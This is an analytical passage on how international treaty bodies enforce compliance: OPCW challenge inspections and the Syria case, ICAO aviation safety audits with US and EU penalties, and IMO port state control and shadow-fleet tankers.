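Routine inspections cover only declared plants, but a challenge inspection can go anywhere. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX*, the accused government has no right to refuse one. The procedure has six steps:

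1. **Request.** The accusing state names the country, the site, the inspectors' point of entry and the suspected breach, and supplies the information behind its suspicion. The request goes to the director-general and to the Executive Council, a body of 41 states elected by the full membership.
2. **Vote.** The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection as frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty's scope. This takes three-quarters of all its members, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part.
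3. **Notice.** The director-general tells the accused government at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country.
4. **Perimeter.** The host can accept the boundary in the request or propose a wider one. If the two sides disagree, the host must bring the inspectors to its proposed boundary within 36 hours of their arrival in the country. Talks there can last another 72 hours, after which the host's boundary stands.
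5. **Access.** The host must let the inspectors into the requested area within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, under managed access. The inspection can last 84 hours, or longer if the host agrees.
6. **Review.** Every member receives the report. The Council considers whether there was a breach and whether the accuser abused the procedure, in which case it may have to bear some of the cost.

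The voting rule favours the accuser, since an abstention has the same effect as a vote to allow the inspection. At the IAEA, by contrast, inspectors need the Board's support to compel a special inspection.

The timetable is more favorable to the accused state, which has five days from the warning (12 hours' notice plus 108 hours) before it must let inspectors into an undeclared site. Within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country, the host must start recording the vehicles that leave the site. The inspectors watch the exits once they get there, but they may not search people or private cars. A government could probably remove documents and small equipment in that time, but it is unlikely to be able to remove a production line, and traces of some chemicals last for years.

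### Why no state has asked for one

No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, although several, including Britain, India and the United States, have rehearsed them.

One possible reason is fear of retaliation, since an accused government could demand an inspection of its accuser's military sites. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, argues that several states could share the risk by making a joint request, and that the Council would block a spiteful counter-request. The second claim is doubtful because the accuser would need 31 votes to block the counter-request, the same number needed to block an honest request.

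A state that requests an inspection also has to explain its suspicions, which may expose its intelligence sources. Around 2000, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the treaty but never asked for an inspection, and Tucker suggested that it was protecting its sources. Greengarden replies that this argument is weaker for Syria, where thousands of videos of attacks were already public.

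A third fear is that inspectors would find nothing and so appear to clear a guilty government. The Barzah research centre near Damascus shows how this could happen. OPCW inspectors visited it in November 2017, under a special Council decision, and saw no sign of a breach. Five months later, American, British and French forces fired 76 missiles at the centre, which they considered part of Syria's chemical weapons programme. The inspectors may have missed something, because Syria had more than five weeks to prepare for their first visit that year, or the intelligence may have been wrong.

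Governments also have easier ways to pursue a suspicion. They can ask the Council to obtain an explanation from the accused government within ten days. Benin, Chad and Mauritania used this procedure in 2025 over allegations of chemical attacks in Sudan. A government that says it has been attacked can invite OPCW experts to analyse samples, as Ukraine has done.

No single explanation covers every case in which states have not requested a challenge inspection. Fear of exposing intelligence sources fits the American dispute with Iran. In Syria, the OPCW already had teams investigating attacks, so a challenge inspection would have added less. Fear of retaliation cannot fully explain the lack of requests, because many small states have few military secrets to protect, but those states also lack the satellites and spies that might reveal a hidden plant. Each year without a request probably makes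 the first one harder, since other governments will treat it as an extraordinary accusation.

### Syria

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin killed more than a thousand people in the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, and President Bashar al-Assad's government joined the treaty in September to avert them. It declared 26 sites and gave up its declared weapons, about 97 percent of which were gone within a year. Syria probably would not have joined without the threat, but its declaration was still dishonest.

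Inspectors eventually identified 26 unresolved issues in Syria's declarations, some involving large quantities of chemical agents. Syrian officials often changed their story when inspectors questioned them. Chemical attacks also continued. Greengarden cites researchers who counted at least 336 during the war and attributed about 98 percent of them to the government.

At first, OPCW fact-finding teams could say whether an attack had happened but not who was responsible. A joint team with the United Nations could name culprits, and it blamed Syrian forces for several attacks. Russia then used its Security Council veto to end the team's mandate in 2017. In June 2018, OPCW members responded by giving the organisation itself the power to identify attackers in Syria, and Russia could not stop them because no state has a veto in the OPCW.

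Syria refused visas to the new investigators, who worked from outside the country. In 2020 they concluded that the Syrian air force had attacked the town of Ltamenah with sarin and chlorine in March 2017. The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities involved, and Syria missed the deadline. In April 2021 the full membership voted by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend some of Syria's rights, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW votes suspend Syria's rights* reported. Syria could no longer vote or stand for the Council. No member had received this penalty before, according to AP (2026).

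Assad's government fell on 8 December 2024. The OPCW wrote to Damascus the next day, and Arias went there in February 2025. The new government let in the investigators Assad had kept out. It agreed to visits to more than 100 suspected sites, and by November 2026 it had handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents.

Inspectors still faced difficulties in Syria despite the government's cooperation. In January 2026 they went to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders that might have been chemical weapons. Syrian officials told them the cylinders had gone to a scrapyard a month earlier, despite an OPCW request to leave them in place. In May inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reported that in August they verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014.

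### What the loss of voting rights changed

The suspension did not make Assad comply. Al-Bab's *Syria's non-compliance over chemical weapons causes dilemma* (2020) had predicted that it would not. Syria held no consultations on its declaration with the OPCW's experts for more than two and a half years. After talks resumed in late 2023, the OPCW still judged the declaration inaccurate and incomplete, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, in Briefing, Told 'Gaps, Inconsistencies and Discrepancies' Persist*. Assad's government was fighting for survival and was never likely to give up a weapon to regain its vote at the OPCW.

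The suspension left all of Syria's duties in place. The treaty does not allow members to expel a state, so the OPCW kept its legal claim to access, and the new government inherited both the obligations and the suspension.

The suspension also gave the other members something to offer Syria's new government. Originally, Syria would regain its rights only after the director-general reported that it had completed every required measure. In November 2025 Arias said that it had not, and by March 2026 only 7 of the 26 issues were closed. The Council nevertheless restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026, citing a "significant change in circumstances". This rewarded cooperation before the work was finished, which was reasonable because the new government had inherited the weapons and lacked the money to destroy them.

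Syria's loss of voting rights can explain only a small part of its new openness. The government had been cooperating for more than a year before it got them back, and it wanted much more from the West. The day before the Council's decision, the United States announced that it would take Syria off its list of state sponsors of terrorism.

### Powerful members

In 2002 the United States pressed the other members to dismiss the OPCW's first director-general, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani. American officials alleged mismanagement. Bustani said the United States wanted him removed because he was trying to bring Iraq into the treaty, which would have sent inspectors there while the United States was making its case for war. Members voted 48 to 7 to dismiss him, with 43 abstentions. A tribunal of the International Labour Organization later found the dismissal improper and awarded him damages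 and his remaining pay, according to the encyclopedia article *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*.

Russia has come under pressure as a suspected violator. Britain blamed it for the 2018 poisoning of the former spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury with a Novichok nerve agent, which Russia denied. OPCW laboratories confirmed which chemical was used but had no mandate to identify the attackers. In February 2026 five European governments told the OPCW that a rare toxin, epibatidine, had poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who died in a Russian prison in 2024. Arias replied that any such use would fall under the treaty. But the OPCW's standing power to name attackers covers only Syria, and its staff cannot open a case on their own initiative.

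The same limit applies in Ukraine, where OPCW experts confirmed three times that samples from the front contained CS, a tear gas that the treaty bans in warfare, but did not determine who had used it. Members must declare their stocks of tear gas but do not have to accept regular inspections of them.

Other members have punished Russia through elections. In 2023 it got 65 votes for a seat on the Executive Council, one short of the minimum, and it has lost every year since. TASS's *Russia remains without seat in OPCW Executive Council after losing vote* (2026) reported that it got only 46 votes in November 2026, against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia. Unlike Syria under suspension, Russia can still vote in the annual conference and stand again. It has withheld the part of its dues that pays for the team investigating attacks in Syria. There is no sign that losing the seat has changed its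 behaviour.

Russia's envoy, Vladimir Tarabrin, complained after the vote that countries with shared military interests would hold more than a third of the Council's seats, according to TASS's *OPCW Executive Council now one-third controlled by allied bloc* (2026). If that count is right, these countries have at least 14 of the 41 seats. That leaves at most 27 votes to block a challenge inspection, and blocking one takes 31. Russia's opponents could therefore demand an inspection on Russian territory without fear that the Council would stop it.

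The OPCW's most immediate problem in late 2026 was unpaid contributions from the United States, its largest contributor. By October the US had paid only 20 percent of its €17 million share for the year, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). The organisation had used up an €8 million reserve and lacked a quarter of its annual budget. Sabrina Dallafior, who succeeded Arias in July, told staff that operations would pause in December while managers revised their plans for 2027, including deployments to Syria.

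## Aviation safety audits and the ICAO

ICAO is a United Nations agency in Montreal with 193 member states. Each state licenses and inspects its own airlines, pilots, mechanics and airports, and ICAO audits how well the state does this. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) draws lessons from ICAO for setting global AI standards.

Under Article 33 of the 1944 Chicago Convention, ICAO's founding treaty, a state must accept the aircraft certificates and pilot licences that another state issues if the issuing state's requirements meet ICAO's minimum standards. An airline can therefore fly to many countries without passing a separate inspection in each. If a government doubts another state's standards, the same article gives it a legal reason to turn away that state's airlines, and most of the enforcement in aviation comes from such refusals.

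### Standards and differences

ICAO's member states elect a Council, which adopts safety standards by a two-thirds vote. A new standard takes effect unless a majority of all member states object. Under Article 38, a state that finds it impracticable to follow a standard must immediately notify ICAO of the difference between the standard and its own practice. A state can therefore opt out of most standards if it does so openly, and foreign pilots then know what to expect in its airspace.

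The system works only if governments know where their rules differ from ICAO's. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, which covers audits up to the end of 2024, found that just over 60 percent of audited states had an effective way to identify and report differences. About 80 percent had trouble publishing the significant ones in the national handbook that pilots consult. A state that has reported no differences may comply fully, or its officials may never have made the comparison.

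### How ICAO audits a government

ICAO has run its audit programme since 1999. A full audit takes a team about two weeks. Auditors may visit an airline or an airport, but only to see how the national authority supervises it.

ICAO auditors look for eight critical elements of a working safety oversight system. A state has to set up the first five: an aviation law, detailed regulations, an authority with enough staff and money, qualified inspectors, and technical guidance for them. The other three are licensing people and companies before they operate, continuing to check them afterwards, and making them fix the problems inspectors find.

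Auditors test these elements with protocol questions, of which the 2020 edition contains 790. Each question covers one element in one of eight subject areas, such as pilot licensing or accident investigation. One question, for example, might be whether the authority tracks an airline's safety faults until the airline has corrected them. If the state can't produce enough evidence, the auditors mark the question "not satisfactory" and record a finding. The state's score is called effective implementation:

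effective implementation = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

A country that builds no aircraft might be exempt from 90 of the 790 questions. If it satisfies 490 of the remaining 700, it scores 70 percent.

Every question counts equally, so an out-of-date manual can lower a state's score as much as a failure to inspect its airlines. ICAO therefore calculates a separate score for the questions that matter most to safety. According to ICAO's *EUR 2025 Annual Safety Report* (2025), European states averaged 77.5 percent on all questions but only 64.8 percent on the priority questions.

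After the audit, the state sends ICAO a plan to correct each fault, and ICAO closes the finding once it has checked the evidence. This can take years. European states had submitted 83 percent of the required plans but reported only 28 percent as complete.

ICAO carried out 20 audits and other checks in 2025, while states postponed another seven, according to Peytchev, Weiss and colleagues (2026) in *Insight*, the audit programme's newsletter. These checks produced 2,862 findings, and ICAO closed 985. At 20 a year, ICAO would need almost ten years to reach every member once, so some scores are many years old. Serkan Simitcioglu, who took over the programme in 2026, wants to explore an age limit for audit results. At the end of 2024, six states, including Somalia and Yemen, had never had an audit.

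### Laws are easier than inspectors

The world average score was 69 percent in 2025, according to ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*, up from about 62 percent in 2014. RASG-APAC's *Report of the Fifteenth Meeting of the Regional Aviation Safety Group* (2025) gives 67.6 percent for Asia and the Pacific. The African Civil Aviation Commission's presentation *ICAO Global Safety Goals and Abuja Targets in Action* (2026) gives an average of 62.2 percent for Africa.

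These averages hide a larger gap between what governments have written into law and what they do. The table gives ICAO's 2024 figures for the first critical element and the last:

| Region | Aviation law | Fixing safety problems |
|---|---|---|
| World | 78% | 57% |
| Europe and North Atlantic | 85% | 70% |
| Middle East | 84% | 61% |
| South America | 78% | 64% |
| North and Central America, Caribbean | 75% | 57% |
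| Asia and Pacific | 69% | 57% |
| Eastern and Southern Africa | 74% | 38% |
| Western and Central Africa | 83% | 36% |

Governments in Western and Central Africa do almost as well as European ones on aviation law, but only about half as well at getting safety problems fixed. A government can copy another country's law, but it has to hire and pay its own inspectors. About 45 percent of states worldwide do not ensure that their aviation or accident-investigation authorities can recruit and keep enough qualified staff. Airlines often pay such people more.

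### Significant safety concerns

ICAO declares a significant safety concern when a fault is too dangerous to leave to a correction plan. This happens when a state lets an airline or other company keep operating without meeting the minimum requirements, and this creates an immediate risk to international flights. ICAO warns all its members and publishes unresolved concerns on its website. ICAO's *Safety Audit Results*, a public page for comparing countries' scores, cautions that such a concern does not necessarily mean that a particular airline is unsafe. The number of significant safety concerns in Africa fell from 15 in 2012 to three in 2025, according to the African Civil Aviation Commission (AFCAC).

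ICAO imposes no fine or flight ban with the warning. Other governments decide what to do about it.

### The American ratings and the European list

After a foreign airliner crashed in New York in 1990, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to assess the aviation authorities of countries whose airlines fly to the United States. It rates the authority rather than individual airlines and uses the same eight critical elements as ICAO, according to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*. The FAA puts countries that meet ICAO's standards in Category 1 and the rest in Category 2. Airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing flights to the United States but may not add any, and American airlines may not sell seats on those flights under their own flight numbers. American inspectors may also check the foreign planes more often on the ground,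 much as port officials inspect foreign ships.

The EU goes further by banning airlines on its Air Safety List, which dates from 2006, from flying to or over the EU. The list can also include airlines that don't fly to Europe, as a warning to travellers, according to Delpero's *Which airlines are banned in the European Union and why?* (2026). In June 2026 the list contained 154 airlines. FlyMag reported that 126 were from 16 countries with inadequate oversight, 22 were from Russia, and the EU had banned the other six individually.

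Thailand's case shows how an ICAO warning leads to other penalties. ICAO declared a significant safety concern in June 2015 over how Thailand certified its airlines, and the FAA moved the country to Category 2 that December. Thailand set up a new aviation authority and required its airlines to reapply for their certificates. ICAO lifted the concern in October 2017, but the FAA did not restore Category 1 until April 2025.

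Mexico recovered much faster. The FAA downgraded it in May 2021, and for more than two years Mexican airlines could not add American routes, while American airlines could still add Mexican ones. Mexico changed its aviation law, accepted American technical help, and regained its top rating in September 2023 (AviTrader, 2023).

Kyrgyzstan, by contrast, was on the EU's list for 20 years. The EU banned all Kyrgyz airlines in 2006 and lifted the ban in June 2026, citing the country's progress in safety oversight. As part of its campaign to end the ban, the Kyrgyz authority had suspended the certificates of five airlines, leaving seven in business, according to ch-aviation's *EU lifts ban on Kyrgyz carriers, adds Air Express Algeria* (2026).

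The difference fits the idea that penalties work better on states that depend on the core members' market, since flights to the United States matter far more to Mexico than flights to Europe do to Kyrgyzstan. But Mexico's government is also larger and richer, so it could have fixed its faults faster under any pressure.

### Whether flying became safer

ICAO's main evidence that its audits work is a comparison of accidents before and after the audits began. ICAO took the lowest yearly rate of fatal accidents between 1975 and 1999 and used it to project how many would occur at later traffic levels. The actual number was lower. But cockpit warning systems, engines and pilot training also improved after 1999, and ICAO gives technology part of the credit. The comparison has no control group, so it can't separate the effect of audits from other causes.

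ICAO also compared states' audit scores with their previous ones in 89 cases between 2014 and 2024. The score rose in 50 cases, by an average of 21 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15. ICAO takes the overall average gain of about five points as a sign that audits improve oversight. The figures also show that many governments slip back after an audit. ICAO considers a state's progress when scheduling visits, so states that have improved may be overrepresented.

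Accident rates offer only weak support. Africa has the lowest average audit score and had the highest accident rate of any region in 2025, at 7.86 accidents per million flights, according to Cyprus Mail's *Flying remains the safest form of long distance travel* (2026). But African airports and aircraft differ from those elsewhere in many ways besides government oversight. The airlines' trade association, IATA, has its own audit. In 2025, airlines that had passed it had 0.98 accidents per million flights, against 2.55 for other airlines (InTravelReport, 2026). Well-run airlines are probably more likely to volunteer for that audit, so the gap may have existed before the audits.

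Better evidence is hard to get because crashes are rare. Airlines made 38 million flights in 2025 and had four fatal accidents, or 0.11 per million. At that rate, a country with 100,000 flights a year would expect one fatal accident every 90 years. Its accident record would take too long to show whether a ban or a new inspectorate had made flying safer. Regulators therefore judge governments by their procedures. This assumes that better procedures prevent crashes, which is reasonable but largely untested.

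### Who pays for a bad rating

These ratings often penalize poor and small countries. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) lists Bangladesh in Category 2, along with six small Caribbean states that share one aviation authority. Most of the 16 countries on the EU list are African. Critics can argue that such governments fail because they can't afford inspectors, and that penalizing their airlines doesn't provide any. A nationwide ban also hurts careful airlines. The United States has a commercial interest in the outcome, since its airlines may gain customers while a foreign competitor can't expand.

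Officials can reduce the harm by first giving a government time to correct its faults. The FAA introduced an informal process for this in 2022. It suspended the policy in 2024 and proposed to drop the process, according to Aviation Week's *FAA eyes changes to foreign civil aviation authority audit program*.

Defenders of the ratings reply that passengers can't inspect an aircraft themselves and depend on someone else to do it. If a government has too few inspectors, nobody knows which of its airlines are careful, which is a good reason to ban them all. When the problem is a single airline, the EU can ban just that one, as it did with Air Express Algeria in June 2026. ICAO also asks rich countries the same questions, and it audited France and the Netherlands in 2025.

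This defence applies better to the European ban than to the American rating. A Category 2 rating lets existing flights continue, so it does little to protect their passengers and mainly puts pressure on the penalised country's government. Neither penalty protects passengers on domestic flights in that country, who may have no safer airline to choose.

But weak administrations can improve. Nigeria's audit score rose from 70.2 percent to a preliminary 91.4 percent in its latest audit, and Côte d'Ivoire scored 93.8 percent, according to AFCAC. Both scores are well above the European average.

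### Russia's leased aircraft

Russia has faced most of the penalties available in aviation. When it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its airlines were flying several hundred aircraft leased from foreign companies. Many were registered in Bermuda or Ireland, whose authorities were responsible for their airworthiness. Western sanctions forced the owners to end the leases, and Bermuda and Ireland suspended the safety certificates because they could no longer supervise the aircraft. That March, Russia passed a law that let its airlines register the planes in Russia and keep flying them. The Chicago Convention forbids registration in two countries at once because dual registration makes it unclear which government is responsible for an aircraft's safety.

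The FAA moved Russia to Category 2 in April 2022, and the EU added 21 Russian airlines to its list of banned carriers. Neither step changed much, since the United States and the EU had already closed their airspace to Russian planes. ICAO declared a significant safety concern about Russia that June. ICAO's European report still showed one unresolved concern in 2025 in the region that includes Russia, probably this one.

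Russia did not reverse the registrations, and its airlines kept using the planes at home but became more careful about flying them abroad, where the owners might seize them. Even China, which had imposed no sanctions, reportedly refused entry to planes without proof that they had left their foreign registers. From 2023 Russia spent public money on settlements with foreign owners, which gave its airlines clear title to many of the aircraft. The risk of losing planes abroad explains Russia's response better than ICAO's warning does, though the warning gave other governments a safety reason to refuse entry.

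### Russia's Council seat

Russia lost its seat on ICAO's Council in the 2022 election. It tried to return in September 2025 but got 87 votes, six short of the 93 it needed (Ryan, *Russia ICAO Rejoin Bid Blocked*). Russia's transport ministry said the result damaged ICAO's authority.

ICAO then enlarged the Council from 36 seats to 40, which gave Russia another chance to win a seat in November 2026. Russia did not stand, and Ethiopia, Türkiye, Oman and Indonesia won the new seats. Ukraine's government said that joint pressure from Ukraine, the United States and European countries had made Russia withdraw, according to UNN's *Ukraine and its partners applied pressure*. The government also accused Russia of still flying aircraft without valid airworthiness certificates and of interfering with navigation signals. Russia denies the interference.

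Russia's campaign in 2025 shows that it wanted a seat on the ICAO Council, but there is no sign that it changed how it registers aircraft, or anything else, to win votes.

### The ruling on flight MH17

On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted two Russians and a Ukrainian in absentia of murder. Australia and the Netherlands also brought a case against Russia to ICAO's Council, which can settle disputes between states under the Chicago Convention. The two countries relied on Article 3 bis, which bars states from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight.

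Russia withdrew from the proceedings in 2024. In May 2025 the Council ruled that Russia had broken its obligations, the first time it had decided the substance of a dispute between members. It then told Russia to negotiate reparations with the two countries. Russia denies any part in the attack and says it will not recognise the ruling, according to РИА Новости's *Россия будет добиваться отмены решения совета ИКАО по MH17* (2026).

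Russia nevertheless appealed to the International Court of Justice in September 2025 and filed its written case on 29 June 2026, according to TASS's *ICAO chooses to simply rubber-stamp MH17 crash investigation*. Its foreign ministry argues that Council members represent governments and are not independent judges. That is accurate, but Russia accepted both this procedure and the right of appeal it is now using when it joined the treaty. ПРАЙМ's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026) reported in November that Russia also hopes to use the case to expose bias among the investigators and courts that blamed it.

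The ruling has therefore brought Russia back into a legal process it had abandoned, but it has not produced an admission or any compensation. Under Article 86 of the Chicago Convention, the appeal suspends the ruling until the Court decides. If Russia loses and still refuses to negotiate, Article 88 provides for suspending its voting rights. The OPCW imposed the same penalty on Syria, but it did not bring Assad's government into compliance.

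## Ship safety, the IMO and inspections in port

The IMO is a United Nations agency in London with 176 member states. Its treaties set rules for building, equipping and crewing ships and for preventing pollution, but it has no inspectors. The flag state, the country where the owner registers the ship, is responsible for enforcing the rules. It certifies that the ship meets them, and on the high seas it is normally the only state with authority over the ship.

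Shipowners can choose their flag. A Greek company can register a tanker in Liberia even if the ship never goes there, and many governments welcome foreign ships for the fees. A registry that enforces the rules strictly may therefore lose business to a more lenient one. Many flag states also leave the technical checks to classification societies, private firms that the shipowner pays.

### Auditing the flag states

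Since 2016 every member state has had to accept an IMO audit, similar to ICAO's, about once every seven years. The auditors check whether the government has put the IMO's treaties into its own law, how it supervises classification societies and whether it investigates accidents. The government then writes a plan to correct any faults.

The IMO publishes no audit score and imposes no penalty, and other governments see only a summary unless the audited state agrees to release more. An audit can still affect how often a state's ships are inspected. Members of the Paris MoU, an agreement among port inspectors in Europe and Canada, inspect low-risk ships less often, and a ship can qualify as low-risk only if its flag state has been audited. But according to the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the flag state only has to prove that the audit took place, so a bad result does not count against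 its ships. Gambia has been audited, but inspectors in the Asia-Pacific region detained ships under its flag in 32 percent of inspections in 2025, the highest rate of any flag with at least 20 inspections, according to the Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025*.

### From inspection to ban

A ship has to enter ports to earn money, and in port it comes under the authority of the local government. Under port state control, governments use this authority to check foreign ships against international rules. The maritime authorities of a region agree on common procedures and share inspection results. A ship that passes in Rotterdam can therefore usually skip an inspection in Hamburg, and inspectors at the next port can see if a ship has a bad record.

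The Paris MoU dates from 1982 and has 28 members, though it suspended Russia in 2022. Asian and Pacific authorities signed the Tokyo MOU in 1993. It still includes Russia, which hosts its database. There are nine regional agreements in all, and the US Coast Guard runs its own programme.

Inspectors can't board every ship, so the Paris MoU's database gives each one a risk score. A tanker, bulk carrier or passenger ship gets two points, and any ship more than 12 years old gets one, according to the Danish Maritime Authority's *Ship risk profile*. Poor records can add as many as two points for the flag, two for the company that runs the ship and one for the classification society. Two or more detentions in the past three years add one more point. A ship that reaches five points is high-risk. Under the Paris MoU's *Selection scheme*, a high-risk ship is due for inspection five to six months after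 its last one, a standard-risk ship after 10 to 12 months and a low-risk ship after 24 to 36 months.

The officer starts by checking the ship's certificates and walking around the ship. If anything looks wrong, the officer inspects the ship more closely and may ask the crew to run a fire drill or lower a lifeboat. Fire safety is the most common problem in both regions. Owners can correct most faults before the ship sails or by an agreed date.

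If sailing would endanger people or the sea, the officer detains the ship until the owner has fixed it. The owner pays for the repairs and loses income for every day the ship is in port. The Paris MoU can also restrict a ship's market access by banning it from all members' ports. It issued 45 bans between 2023 and 2025. Of these, 33 were for repeated detentions, and most of the rest were for failing to go to the agreed repair yard.

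In 2025 Paris MoU members carried out 16,474 inspections, which led to 688 detentions (4.18 percent) and 19 bans. Tokyo MOU members carried out 35,546, the most in their history, and detained 1,255 ships (3.53 percent). They inspected about two-thirds of all the ships that visited the region.

### How a flag's record affects its ships

The Paris MoU publishes a yearly ranking that puts each flag on a white, grey or black list. The ranking compares the flag's detentions over three years with an acceptable rate of 7 percent and allows for luck. If inspectors have checked the flag's ships N times, the two limits are:

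black limit = 0.07N + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93)

white limit = 0.07N − 0.5 − 1.645 × √(N × 0.07 × 0.93)

The Paris MoU puts a flag on the black list if it has more detentions than the black limit, and on the white list if it has fewer than the white limit. For 300 inspections, the limits are about 28.8 and 13.2 detentions. The Paris MoU then repeats the calculation with higher acceptable detention rates to grade the flags on the black list. At an acceptable rate of 10 percent, the limit for 300 inspections is about 39, and a flag with more detentions than that is graded at least "medium to high risk".

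Consider a 20-year-old bulk carrier whose operator has an average record. It gets two points for its type and one for its age, and the flag can add up to two more:

| Flag's detentions in 300 inspections | List | Ship's points | Time between inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | White | 3 | 10–12 months |
| 20 | Grey | 3 | 10–12 months |
| 35 | Black, medium risk | 4 | 10–12 months |
| 40 | Black, medium to high risk | 5 | 5–6 months |

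Under the worst of these flags, the ship would face six or seven regular inspections in three years instead of about three. Under a white flag, but not a grey one, the same ship could go two to three years between inspections if its operator and classification society had top records and recent inspections had found few faults.

A flag with fewer than 30 inspections in three years isn't placed on any list. This is unfair to small, careful registries, whose ships can't qualify as low-risk. It also helps owners of substandard ships, who can escape the extra points by moving from a black-listed flag to a registry with too few inspections to be ranked.

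Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, all big open registries, accounted for 35 percent of Paris MoU inspections in 2025. All three are on the white list of better-performing flags, though Panama is near the bottom of it. The worst-ranked flag was Cameroon, whose ships were detained in almost a third of inspections over three years.

### Whether port control raised standards

The Tokyo MOU regards a falling accident rate and its strong correlation with the detention rate as proof that inspections work, according to *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*. But better ship designs or stricter insurers could have reduced both accidents and detentions. The detention rate is hard to interpret because it rises when ships get worse and when inspectors get stricter or better at choosing which ships to board. In the Asia-Pacific region, it fell from 3.67 percent in 2015 to 2.31 percent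 in 2021, rose to 4.32 percent in 2023 and has since fallen again. The Paris MoU's rate has risen from about 3 percent in 2019, and its leaders consider the increase a possible sign of declining standards.

The ten flags on the Paris MoU's black list accounted for about 5 percent of inspections between 2023 and 2025, but about 20 percent of detentions. Most ships in European ports therefore fly flags with better records, as we would expect if inspections had discouraged shipowners from using flags with poor records. Customers and insurers may also avoid ships with those flags, so inspections probably explain only part of the pattern.

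Some substandard ships may have moved to other regions. In the Black Sea, inspectors detained 6.78 percent of the ships they inspected in 2025, the highest rate since 2007, according to IIMS's *Black Sea MoU publishes Port State Control Annual Report 2025*. In West Africa, Côte d'Ivoire reported 468 inspections and no faults, according to the Abuja MoU's *Report of Annual Port State Inspection Data (APSID 2025)*. Neighbouring Ghana found faults in 45 percent of its 288 inspections. The difference probably comes from the inspections or the reporting, since ships calling at Ivorian ports are unlikely to be so much better.

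An owner who wants to avoid scrutiny can therefore send ships elsewhere, but these figures don't show how many owners have done so for that reason. Ships registered in Cameroon, Tanzania, Togo, Palau and Comoros had high detention rates in both the Paris and Tokyo regions in 2025, so some of the worst ships still call at ports with strict inspections.

### Ships of states that never ratified

The main IMO treaties have a rule, called "no more favourable treatment", that stops a government from protecting its ships from a treaty by not joining it. Under Article 5(4) of MARPOL, the IMO's main pollution treaty, members must apply its requirements to the ships of non-members as far as necessary to ensure that those ships are no better off. Chile, for example, had not ratified the treaty on ballast water by the end of 2025, but Australia had, so a Chilean ship in an Australian port has to meet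 the treaty's standards.

The rule is consistent with the principle of consent, because Chile itself takes on no obligation. Its shipowners have to comply only if they want to use the ports of states that have joined. The Montreal Protocol puts similar pressure on non-parties by restricting trade with them.

Taiwan is an extreme case, since it is not a UN member and can't join the IMO. Tokyo MOU members inspect its ships anyway. In 2025 Taiwan ranked fifth among 66 flags and had no detentions for the second year running, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwanese-flagged ships rank 5th in 2025 Asia-Pacific port inspections*. Being outside the IMO made little difference in this case because Taiwanese shipowners depend on other countries' ports.

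### Tankers under false flags

Port control has much less effect on ships that can earn money without visiting strict ports. Hundreds of tankers, many of them old, carry Russian and Iranian oil in defiance of Western sanctions. Their owners hide behind shell companies and often change the ships' names and flags. This "shadow fleet" carries about 80 percent of Russia's oil exports, according to a French estimate in EU Insider's *Europe Agrees to Board More Shadow-Fleet Tankers*. The sanctions are not IMO rules, but some of the tankers also sail with forged registrations, which undermines flag-state enforcement.

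Many of these tankers pass the coasts of Paris MoU members without stopping, so they avoid the usual port inspections. They mostly load and unload in ports whose governments want the trade. European navies have instead used a provision of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Tua explains in *U.S. Boardings Neutralize Iranian Regime's Shadow Fleet* that a warship may board a vessel on the high seas if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the vessel has no nationality. A ship that falsely claims a flag can be treated as having no nationality.

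The tanker *Midag* shows that detecting a violation may have little consequence. In May 2026, under the name *Midas* and the flag of Panama, it called at a Russian oil terminal and apparently took on cargo. The United States sanctioned it later that month for carrying Iranian oil. By July it had a new name and was falsely claiming the flag of Zimbabwe. EU forces boarded it in the Mediterranean on 13 November, confirmed that the flag was false and let it sail on, according to The Insider's *EU forces board Russian "shadow fleet" tanker* (2026).

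The EU's Mediterranean mission has no port of its own where it can hold a tanker, so it depends on a member state to offer one and bear the cost. The Insider's *EU naval mission targeting Russia's "shadow fleet" has no port* (2026) quotes a security researcher who says that most tankers detained by European states were sailing again within days or weeks. The United States went further with two Iran-linked tankers it boarded in the Indian Ocean in April 2026, using its courts to seize both ships and about 4 million barrels of oil, worth nearly $600 million.

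On 4 December 2026 about 40 countries met in Paris to discuss the shadow fleet, and 17 of them, with Ukraine and the EU, promised more boardings and inspections. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, counted 18 operations so far, six of them French. He said that even isolated boardings forced Russia to change routes, escort tankers and put some of them under its own flag, according to LB.ua's *40 країн домовилися посилити боротьбу з тіньовим флотом* (2026). But 18 operations are few beside the 677 ships under EU sanctions. Ukraine's foreign minister told the meeting that tankers under sanctions had carried 58 percent of Russia's crude oil in October.

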